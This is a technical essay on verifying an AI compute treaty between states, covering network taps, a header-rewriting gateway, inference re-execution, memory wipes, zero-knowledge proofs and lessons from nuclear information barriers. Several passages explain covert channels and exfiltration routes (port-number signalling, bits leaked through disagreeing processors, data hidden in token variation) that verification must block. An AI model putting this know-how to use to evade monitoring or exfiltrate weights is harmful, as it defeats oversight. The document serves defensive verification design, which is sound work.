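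The number of checks needed to detect a given rate of violations does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a share *q* of requests breaks the rules, *n* random checks miss them all with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 3,000 checks, a prover who breaks the rules in 0.1% of requests has a 5% chance of escaping detection. Cankaya assumes that 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests. If the prover made only 300 forbidden requests that day, the same 3,000 checks would have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of detecting any of them. Sampling therefore suits rules against large-scale violations much better than rules against rare, dangerous requests.

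### Splitters, one-way links and duplicated processors

In this design, the two states have to agree only on simple optical parts, such as the splitter on the tap's output, that control which processor receives which data. No digital chip needs to be trusted by both states.

The one-way links use optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction. The sending end also has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover can add splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. Parts that inspectors can examine properly only by destroying them should be easy to replace, so that either state can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

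The facility contains at least three sets of processors with different hardware and software, so the parties don't all have to trust the same chip. Washington trusts one set, Beijing another, and a third party yet another. All the sets get the same inputs, and nothing leaves the facility unless their outputs match. Washington can believe the verdict because the processors it trusts produced it, and Beijing knows that the message contains no stolen data because the processors it trusts produced the same message.

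Requiring agreement also lets any party block a verdict. Beijing could have its processor disagree to delay an embarrassing result, and Washington could have its processor disagree on chosen verdicts to leak data, at one bit per verdict. In the simplest scheme, leaking a 256-bit key would take 256 verdicts, about half of them faulty. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that might help settle disagreements. When two competing servers give different outputs for the same AI model, the protocol identifies the correct one in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically. Protocols of this kind typically compare intermediate results at the midpoint and then keep halving the disputed part. For a computation of a million steps, a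 referee needs about 20 rounds and then has to repeat only one step.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing traffic does not stop the prover from hiding messages in it. Each packet has a header with delivery details, some of which the sending computer can choose freely. For example, a computer opening a connection picks a port number for the replies. By choosing between ports 5000 and 5001, it can send one secret bit. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 1,000 connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes a day this way. Re-execution cannot reveal the message because no computation determines which port the computer should have chosen.

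The Secure Gateway Device rewrites packet headers to keep them from carrying hidden messages. It sets unused bits to zero, replaces port numbers and the starting numbers that connections use to keep packets in order, and hashes only the contents. A fixed rule for choosing the new numbers would also prevent hidden messages, but outsiders who can predict these numbers can hijack connections. The numbers therefore have to be random, and whichever state chose them could use them to send its own hidden messages.

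A joint coin flip solves this problem by combining two numbers, one from each state's device, that the devices commit to before either number is revealed. If Beijing's number is 0110 and Washington's is 1011, the gateway writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. Without the commitments, the device that revealed its number last could control the result by choosing that number. Numbers this short would be easy to guess from their hashes, so each device would have to commit to a long list of numbers or add a secret random string. The gateway uses the results in a fixed order, and both devices can check the rewritten packets through splitters.

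Rewriting makes the gateway much more complicated than a tap. It has to store each original port so that replies reach the right program, and adjust the sequence number of every later packet. At about 200 bytes per connection, 1,000 connections need about 200 kilobytes, which is more than the main memory of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip.

The hashes can also leak information to the verifier. Chatbots often send an answer one token at a time. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

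### Whether a tap should recognise files

Cankaya leaves open whether a tap should recognise whole files. In his simplest version, one hash may cover the end of one file and the start of the next, so Washington has to request enough consecutive hashes to cover a complete file. A tap that recognised files could give each its own hash, and Washington could then ask for every file large enough to hold a model's weights.

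File recognition belongs outside the module, according to the four questions for deciding what a module must do itself. The recorded bytes already show where each file begins and ends, so nobody has to measure this as the traffic passes. Finding the boundaries requires no secret or immediate action, and the facility can do it later. A tap that recognized files would need a program for each file format. These programs would have to read data written by the prover, who might design a file to exploit a flaw in them.

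The gateway has to rewrite packet headers before the packets leave, and operators don't usually store the headers. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the verifier's storage would roughly triple if the operator had to keep them to reproduce the hashes. It is therefore reasonable to let the module handle the headers but not the contents.

Without file recognition, Washington has to find particular files using a manifest that the prover wrote. Suppose the prover labels a terabyte of forbidden weights as chatbot answers. A data centre with 100,000 chips might send out 3,500 terabytes a day, so 3,000 random checks of that day's traffic would have about a 58% chance of hitting the weights at least once. A tap that recognised files would probably have a better chance, unless the prover split the weights into small files.

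### A small instructor and a powerful executor

Rerunning a large model requires AI chips, which are far too complex for either state to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore divides each party's equipment in the facility into an instructor and an executor. The instructor is a small device that holds the prover's claimed result. It gives the model and the question to the executor, a powerful AI server, and compares its output with the claimed result. The executor never receives the claimed result, so a compromised executor cannot copy it.

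This works only if the result is hard to guess. An executor has almost no chance of guessing thousands of numbers from inside a model, but it could easily guess whether the screening software should output "permitted" or "forbidden". The prover also supplies the inputs, so it could hide the false result among them for an executor with a matching trojan. Using executors from several makers would make this harder, since the prover would have to compromise all of them.

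Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype, as evidence that the trusted part can be small. TrustGuard repeats another processor's arithmetic before it lets any output through. Its checking circuit takes 3,543 lines of hardware description, about twice as many as the four trusted components of OctopOS.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Re-execution is difficult because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it processes together.

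Cankaya wants operators to record these details so that the facility can repeat the additions in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that two common inference programs can give identical results without slower settings if the checker has the right information. Exact repetition slows training more than inference. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report a slowdown of 1.6–8.2% for a small model on eight chips. For one common way of dividing a model among chips, the available exact settings reduce communication speed by 64–89%.

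If the facility tolerates small differences, a prover can hide data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studied this as a way to steal a company's model. Its method reruns the model with the same random seed and estimates how likely each recorded token was. For a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited a thief to sending less than 0.5% of the maximum hidden data, with a false alarm rate of 0.01%. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

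That protection is much weaker for a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 hidden bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden data would add up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send a terabyte in less than three days.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a verification system around this measure. A device controlled by the verifier commits to all traffic, and the prover has to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs predicts randomly chosen outputs well. If that work predicts a token with probability *p*, the token contains −log₂ *p* unexplained bits, which is one bit at 50% and about 0.015 bits at 99%. The verifier can therefore limit how much of any forbidden work's results could get out, and doesn't have to recognise the work itself. For the check, either party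 could repeat the permitted work in an enclosure that the other controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

### Work whose results stay inside

Even with all these limits, a state could train a forbidden model, leave it on the data centre's disks, and collect the disks when it abandons the treaty. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway only keeps the results of hidden work from leaving and does not directly prevent the work itself.

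In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect hidden training. Each AI chip would occasionally hash the model weights in its memory and save the hash, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would collect hashes from a sample of chips, check that each matched a declared run, and repeat parts of that run. But the chip's firmware would have to record these hashes, so the chip would be part of the trusted base.

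Newer proposals test the memory from outside. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it from random positions. A machine that kept a hidden model would not have room for all the random data, so it would get some answers wrong or have to fetch them from elsewhere. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, based on tests on Nvidia H200 chips, that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow. A monthly wipe would take up about 3% of the system's working time. Skipping the disks would shorten the wipe to 43 minutes, but a prover would most likely hide a model on them.

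The verifier also has to know that the answers come from the machine being tested. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can measure this difference.

Taps between the chips could observe hidden training directly, but they cost more. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the site would cost less than 0.01% of a data centre's price, while optical taps inside it that record random samples would cost 0.2–1.5%. The shortest links use copper, and tapping those would require help from network equipment makers.

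Power measurements could reveal large amounts of hidden work, since re-executing the declared work also shows how much energy it should take. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that the verifier's cluster will differ from the prover's in its chips, firmware and cooling. Even under their tightest restrictions, 5.9% of capacity remained unexplained, which would equal the work of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

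### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the confidential data the prover used. With such proofs, the verifier's processors would never have to handle that data, so the facility would be unnecessary.

The proofs are slow, but proving only a sample of requests makes them manageable for inference. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier would have 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips. But the proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they do not exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounded results.

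Anchuri and colleagues reduced the proving time for a model with 7 billion weights from minutes to milliseconds by checking only randomly chosen parts of the computation. This provides less certainty than a full proof.

Training is much harder to prove. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the extra cost to 2–10%, or $2–10 million for a $100 million training run, and have a working prototype in about 36 months. The developer would hash intermediate results during training, and taps would hash the traffic between servers. An auditor would later pick a training step and some random entries in its results. The developer would repeat the step on ordinary chips and prove only those entries. If at least 1% of the results were wrong, an auditor who picked 4,605 entries would almost certainly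 notice.

The costs and the schedule are estimates. Nobody has produced such a proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle there. Their design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are increasingly important.

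A proof that declared work was correct also does not rule out undeclared work, so taps, guards and inspected cables would still be necessary.

### Whether trust has only moved

The tap is small because the difficult work happens elsewhere, but the trusted base includes everything that could falsify the evidence or leak secrets, wherever it is. One hidden fibre that bypassed the taps could transmit the results of forbidden work without leaving a hash. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of every cable in a building with 100,000 chips, even as repairs change the cabling. Guards would have to watch who enters and what they touch. The chips would also have to be unable to communicate by radio, sound or power line.

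The facility may be an even greater problem. It is programmable and far larger than any module, and it gives processors chosen by a rival access to the prover's weights and users' data. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits from it could matter, and he has not settled how to install its equipment or supply it with power securely. A critic could reasonably object that nobody can fully inspect the facility, which is also true of the chip it replaces.

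The optical parts that both states must trust are easier to examine than a chip, and guards from both states can watch the same door. The facility might need only three server racks, which the states could guard much more carefully than a whole data centre. An attacker would have to defeat several different processors at once without causing a visible failure. If one device becomes suspect, the parties can replace it without replacing any AI chips.

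This defence is fairly convincing against a prover who wants to break the treaty, because hidden training takes weeks and has to escape every check during that time. It protects secrets less well, because a thief has to succeed only once. A hidden channel of one kilobit a second would take about 250 years to leak a terabyte of weights, but a quarter of a second to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Duplicate processors help only if they don't share a flaw, such as a bug in software that all three use.

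The design also needs guards on site at all times. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, so a post with one guard from each state takes ten, and one post at each of 100 data centres would take 1,000. This seems affordable for a few very large data centres but increasingly difficult for hundreds of smaller ones. For the few large sites, relying on guards instead of a complex trusted chip is probably a good trade, because states have much more experience of guarding buildings than of proving that such a chip contains no trojan.

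### What the verifier gives up

Compared with a capable module on each chip, this design has several disadvantages:

- It cannot stop a forbidden job as it starts.
- It requires a lot of storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year for 100,000 chips, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They put this at less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and expect that more efficient formats could greatly reduce it.
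- It depends on reproducible computation. An operator who loses an old software version or a record of how many requests ran together may fail a check despite having kept the treaty.
- It can miss work whose results never leave the building, unless the parties add memory wipes, taps between chips or other measures.
- It complicates training across several data centres. A reader of Cankaya's draft on LessWrong suggested that this might still be possible if every site involved were monitored and their hashes matched.

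### What exists so far

| Part | Most advanced version |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters | On sale in large numbers |
| Network taps | In commercial use, including 60 devices at Frankfurt's stock exchange |
| Hashing of a 400-gigabit link | Measured on a server by Amodo Design |
| Header rewriting | Built on a network switch, for an owner who trusts the switch |
| Secure Gateway Device | Software simulation at about 39 megabits a second |
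| Exact repetition of inference | Demonstrated on a model with 4 billion weights |
| Memory wipes | Early tests on H200 chips |
| Proofs of inference | Measured on a model with 13 billion weights |
| Proofs of a full large training run | On paper |
| Facility with three parties' processors | On paper |

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested hashing methods on a server with 32 processor cores, which is far from a minimal trusted base. The two fastest methods could keep up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but no method could keep up with the smallest packets.

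Both of the fastest methods also use a secret key, which makes them a poor fit for Cankaya's tap. Beijing would need the key to check that the tap was sending only hashes. But neither method is designed to resist somebody who knows the key, so Beijing might then be able to create false traffic that matched an old hash. BLAKE3, the ordinary hash function in the test, kept up only when packets reached 9,000 bytes.

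A dedicated circuit could avoid this problem. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published results for the hash function SHA-3 that twelve copies of a hashing circuit could handle 410 gigabits a second. They would take up about 13% of a programmable chip that costs roughly $4,000. The tap would still need optical receivers, which contain complex signal processors.

The complete system also needs testing by people trying to defeat it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month project in which one group builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. It cites a review by Amodo Design that rates this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field.

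## How negotiated monitoring equipment gains requirements

A design made of simple parts can become complicated when governments negotiate over it. Requirement creep is the gradual growth of a device's specification as states, agencies and technical reviewers add functions and safeguards. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they can make the device too complex for either side to vouch for.

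Complexity grows faster than the number of functions because functions can affect one another. Whiteson and MacArthur (1999) warn in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* that secrets can leak through interactions between parts that are each secure. Three functions form 3 pairs to check, six form 15, and ten form 45.

No states have negotiated a verification module for AI chips yet. The closest precedent is in nuclear arms control, where engineers have worked since the late 1980s on devices that two states that distrust each other could rely on.

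### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

A state that dismantles warheads may have to show inspectors that an object is a warhead. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the full measurement might also reveal the mass, shape and exact composition of the plutonium. An information barrier protects these details by keeping the measurement inside a closed device and showing only pass or fail, often as a green or red light.

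The host, the state that owns the warhead, is in the prover's position and needs to know that the device leaks nothing. The inspectors are in the verifier's position and need to know that its light shows the true result. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that no information barrier has met both conditions in almost thirty years of research.

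### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed the Trilateral Initiative, under which the agency would inspect plutonium released from the two states' weapons programmes. The parties agreed on three questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether it holds less than one-tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239 (as weapons-grade plutonium does), and whether the plutonium's mass is above an agreed threshold (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*).

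The list of safeguards grew even though the list of questions stayed short. *Information Barrier Functional Requirements* (MacArthur and Whiteson, 1998), written for a workshop, already had nine groups of requirements, including maintenance, error handling and hidden data paths. By 2001 the experts had provisionally agreed on a specification for the AVNG system, which combined a gamma-ray detector with a neutron counter. The table shows some of the safeguards that were in the specification, in the finished system, or proposed along the way.

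| Safeguard | Reason | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| An open mode that displays the full measurement | Lets inspectors test the device on plutonium that isn't secret | Inspectors |
| Sensors that recognise two grooves in a special container | Stop the open mode from running on a secret object | Host |
| Separate computers for measurement and control, with a one-way link | Keep the measuring computer from behaving differently when the object is secret | Inspectors |
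| A watchdog that cuts the power | Erases secret data if somebody intrudes | Host |
| Fire sensors and forced clearing of memory | Prevent leaks in an emergency | Host |
| Error codes that only the host can read (proposed) | Help to find faults that occur in secure mode | Host |
| A one-way barrier for those error codes (proposed) | Shows that the host isn't using the display to tamper | Inspectors |

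Several of these safeguards exist only because of other safeguards. Without an open mode, for example, AVNG would not have to recognise special containers. Langner and colleagues suggested the error codes after two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see what was wrong.

The second of those prototypes, which American engineers demonstrated in 2000 outside the Trilateral Initiative, also measured six attributes instead of three. The additions were the plutonium's age, its symmetry, and whether it was an oxide. Kütt and Glaser report that the prototype needed four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them.

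AVNG was limited to the original three questions. The United States paid for it, and the Russian institute VNIIEF built it (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). The engineers first tried to assemble the control electronics from individual components. According to Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, more than a hundred signal lines made this version unreliable, so the engineers switched to ready-made industrial modules. The finished system filled a shielded room.

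VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG in June 2009, more than seven years after the contract. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, gave instructions by telephone and watched video of the tests afterwards. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at the camera and handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in the day's recording (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010, *AVNG Authentication Features*).

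The demonstration increased the observers' confidence, but it used plutonium reference samples, not warheads, so its success did not mean the equipment was accepted for real inspections. Creep was not the main reason the Initiative ended. *Verification Is Possible* attributes its end to political changes in both countries. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, thinks AVNG took much too long, but attributes part of the delay to budgets and policymakers.

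### Functions that nobody asked for

Whiteson and MacArthur recommended commercial hardware and software where practical, which makes a device easier to buy and maintain. A later American system, NG-AMS, followed this approach and ran Windows XP on its main computer. Karpius and Williams found in *Designing Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware* that the unused parts of Windows XP became a serious problem. Manufacturers add functions to sell a product to many customers, and inspectors have to examine every function in case it affects the result.

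Karpius and Williams then designed a smaller device to see how much they could remove. Plain logic chips would count the neutrons, and the gamma-ray circuit would have fixed settings and examine only a narrow range of energies. The mass and isotope measurements would both still need calculations with fractions, so the design kept a microprocessor that could do them. The question the device must answer therefore limits how small its designers can make it.

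The next American project instead expanded the list of materials to measure. *Concepts for the Measurements Subsystems of the Third Generation Attributes Measurement System* (2012) adds highly enriched uranium and high explosives. Kütt and Glaser note that nobody built a prototype.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began in 2007 with the simpler task of developing a cheap, portable information barrier that could identify a radioactive source. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes two prototypes that showed a green light for cobalt-60, which stood in for the plutonium in a mock weapon. Both worked in a joint exercise in June 2009, but the exercise did not include authenticating host-supplied equipment.

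The partners next had the device check the ratio of plutonium isotopes. After tests in Scotland in 2012, they changed its analysis to improve accuracy. They also wrote its software in both the high-level language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. The output remained pass or fail. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) calls the result a research tool that would be challenging to use in real inspections.

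These additions were planned steps in a research project, so they are a weak example of creep. A 2010 exercise at a British weapons laboratory is a better example of how outside agencies add requirements. Explosives and fire regulations disrupted the inspectors' plans and reduced their time in the building. Changing a facility's procedures for inspections may also require the consent of every domestic regulator.

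### Equipment under INF and START

States have used equipment under actual treaties to answer narrower questions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. American inspectors X-rayed canisters leaving the missile plant at Votkinsk and used neutron detectors at missile bases to distinguish the SS-25's single warhead from the SS-20's three. Even these checks led to a dispute in March 1990, when the Soviet Union sent missiles out of the plant without X-rays because the two states disagreed about how to operate the machine. They later settled the dispute.

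Under the START treaties on long-range weapons, inspectors used neutron counters to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. If the declaration is true, the object holds no nuclear secrets, so the counter needs no information barrier. Both states accepted this equipment, probably because it had so few requirements.

### A detector built around a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to reverse the trend by building an information barrier from an Apple IIe computer. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, about one-sixteenth as many as the smallest Ibex core. They argue that nobody in the 1970s could have planted a backdoor in it to defeat a device that did not yet exist. Enthusiasts have photographed and reconstructed the whole circuit. A state could still make a counterfeit 6502 today, so Kütt and Glaser plan to study ways to compare chips with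 the known design, for example with X-ray microscopes.

The device compares an object with a template, a measurement of a reference warhead that both states accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. Then it computes

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in range *i* and *T*ᵢ is the number in the template. If the template has 10,000 in one range and the object has 10,300, that range adds 300² / 10,000 = 9. The object fails if the sum over all 12 ranges is too large. In 150 measurements of each, the device clearly distinguished a cobalt-60 source from the same source with a little caesium-137 added. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

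This simplicity limits what the device can do. It does not measure neutrons, and it cannot determine the plutonium's mass or isotope ratio. Karpius and Williams calculate that ratio from gamma rays at 642 and 646 kiloelectronvolts, but the detector on the Apple IIe blurs a line in that region to a width of about 45 kiloelectronvolts, so it cannot separate the two. The device can only report that an object resembles the reference warhead, so inspectors need another way to establish that the reference is genuine. It also has to store the template, which is secret. Besides the processor, the trusted base includes the detector's high-voltage supply and the chip that digitises its signals, since either could also falsify the result.

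### Methods that avoid trusted electronics

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical form of zero-knowledge proof. Inspectors send neutrons through a warhead onto gel detectors, where the neutrons produce visible bubbles. The host secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead brings the total to a fixed number. For example, if 300 neutrons should register at one detector, the host preloads it with 700 bubbles to bring the total to 1,000.

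A genuine warhead gives a total of about 1,000 in every detector, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design, while a fake gives different totals. The inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the tested object, so the host cannot prepare a special set for a fake. Nobody has to trust a computer, but the method still needs a genuine reference warhead, and it can show only whether the tested object matches that reference.

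### The 25 design goals of flexHEG

The researchers Petrie and Aarne propose 25 design goals for their guarantee processor and its enclosure. The list shows how much a module might contain before negotiations begin. It is not evidence that requirements creep has happened, because no government has negotiated it.

The table sorts the goals by who mainly benefits. "Operator" means the company that runs the data centre, and "prover" means the state that wants to protect its secrets. Some goals help more than one party, so the sorting is a matter of judgement.

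| Who mainly benefits | Goals that add trusted parts | Goals that add none directly |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | General-purpose logic; access to workload data; accurate timekeeping; control over the chip; protection against non-invasive attacks; resistance to invasive attacks | No intentional security flaws |
| Prover | – | No backdoors for surveillance or control |
| Verifier and prover | Automated checks; confidential and authenticated communication; confidential storage; secure updates | Third parties can verify the system; ready by 2027; works with different chips; can be added at short notice |
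| Operator | – | Low cost; low power use; compatible cooling; standard racks and connections; little effect on network speed; few false alarms; reliable hardware; compliance is simple to show; little effect on developers' work |

Ten of the 25 goals add trusted parts, and each has a good reason. Some goals also make others necessary. Control over the chip requires an enclosure that can resist attack, and rules that can change require a secure way to update them.

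The operator's goals can also enlarge the trusted base indirectly. For example, a module that must not slow the network needs faster encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an acceptable increase in cost might be 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the module, and 20% if leaders strongly support it. They set no comparable limit on the amount of circuitry that inspectors would have to examine. A limit in gate equivalents and kilobytes would force negotiators to remove something before adding anything else.

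Two of the shared goals, compatibility with different chips and installation at short notice, favour a flexible product. Flexibility also made commercial parts hard for Karpius and Williams to authenticate. But Petrie and Aarne say a system that meets only some of the goals could be useful for a narrower purpose.

### What held creep back

A fixed list of outputs was the most successful limit. AVNG's designers spent years on the same three questions, and Luke considers a narrowly defined problem the most obvious necessity for joint design. But the safeguards behind fixed outputs can still multiply. Whiteson and MacArthur recommend trying to eliminate a risk before adding hardware or software to control it. AVNG follows this rule by having no permanent memory for measurements, so there is no such memory to protect.

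Joint design also helped. Thron and colleagues report that the American observers recognised every component of AVNG because they had discussed the plans for years. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend a joint specification that covers the data, analysis, hardware and software. But joint design gives each side more chances to ask for additions, and it takes time. Luke describes meetings twice a year and monthly calls, and says staff turnover caused some of AVNG's delays.

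Giving each task its own device makes each device easier to understand. In AVNG, for example, the watchdog controls the power but does not exchange data with the measuring equipment. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* argues instead for a single reprogrammable device that the parties would learn to authenticate once and then use for many measurements. In *Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement System*, DeSimone, Thron and MacArthur (2009) also value software because it can adapt to changing requirements and negotiated positions. That adaptability saves engineering work, but it also makes agreeing to another function much easier.

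Random selection makes the remaining functions easier to check, but does not reduce their number. In the UK-Norway design, inspectors can ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. Suppose a host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and three to take apart. If taking a device apart always reveals tampering, the host's best strategy is to alter two of the ten. There is then a 13% chance that the inspectors use an altered device and find no tampering in the three they take apart, and a 53% chance that they catch the host.

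The host may refuse to hand over a part that has processed secret data. Norway and the United Kingdom would let inspectors check every module after use except the one that processes the data, which inspectors would most want to see. They would have to examine spare copies of that module instead.

### How far the comparison holds

Warheads change slowly, so a plutonium isotope test that made sense in 2001 still made sense when VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG in 2009. Over a similar period, AI developers changed their chips, number formats and training methods several times. A fixed test that separates training from inference could become useless within a few years, so the parties to an AI treaty would have a better reason to keep adding functions than the parties to a warhead treaty.

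AI chips also handle far more data. The Apple IIe handles at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second, while an H100's NVLink connections can carry 900,000 bytes in a single clock cycle of the Apple IIe's processor. An old processor might be able to sign a daily report, but it could not inspect an AI chip's traffic.

In other ways, the AI problem is easier. Langner and colleagues could not give inspectors representative samples for testing because the real objects were secret. Two states with AI industries could test a module on public models and ordinary chips as often as they liked. Random selection would also work better, since a data centre needs thousands of identical modules, while a warhead facility might have only a few information barriers.

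The comparison holds best for measurements that do not depend on how developers use AI. A byte count or a hash means the same thing whatever a chip is running, so the parties could fix those outputs in the treaty. Recognising file formats or training methods is a reasonable addition, but it would need constant revision. If this were done outside the module, the parties could revise it without changing a circuit that both have already inspected.
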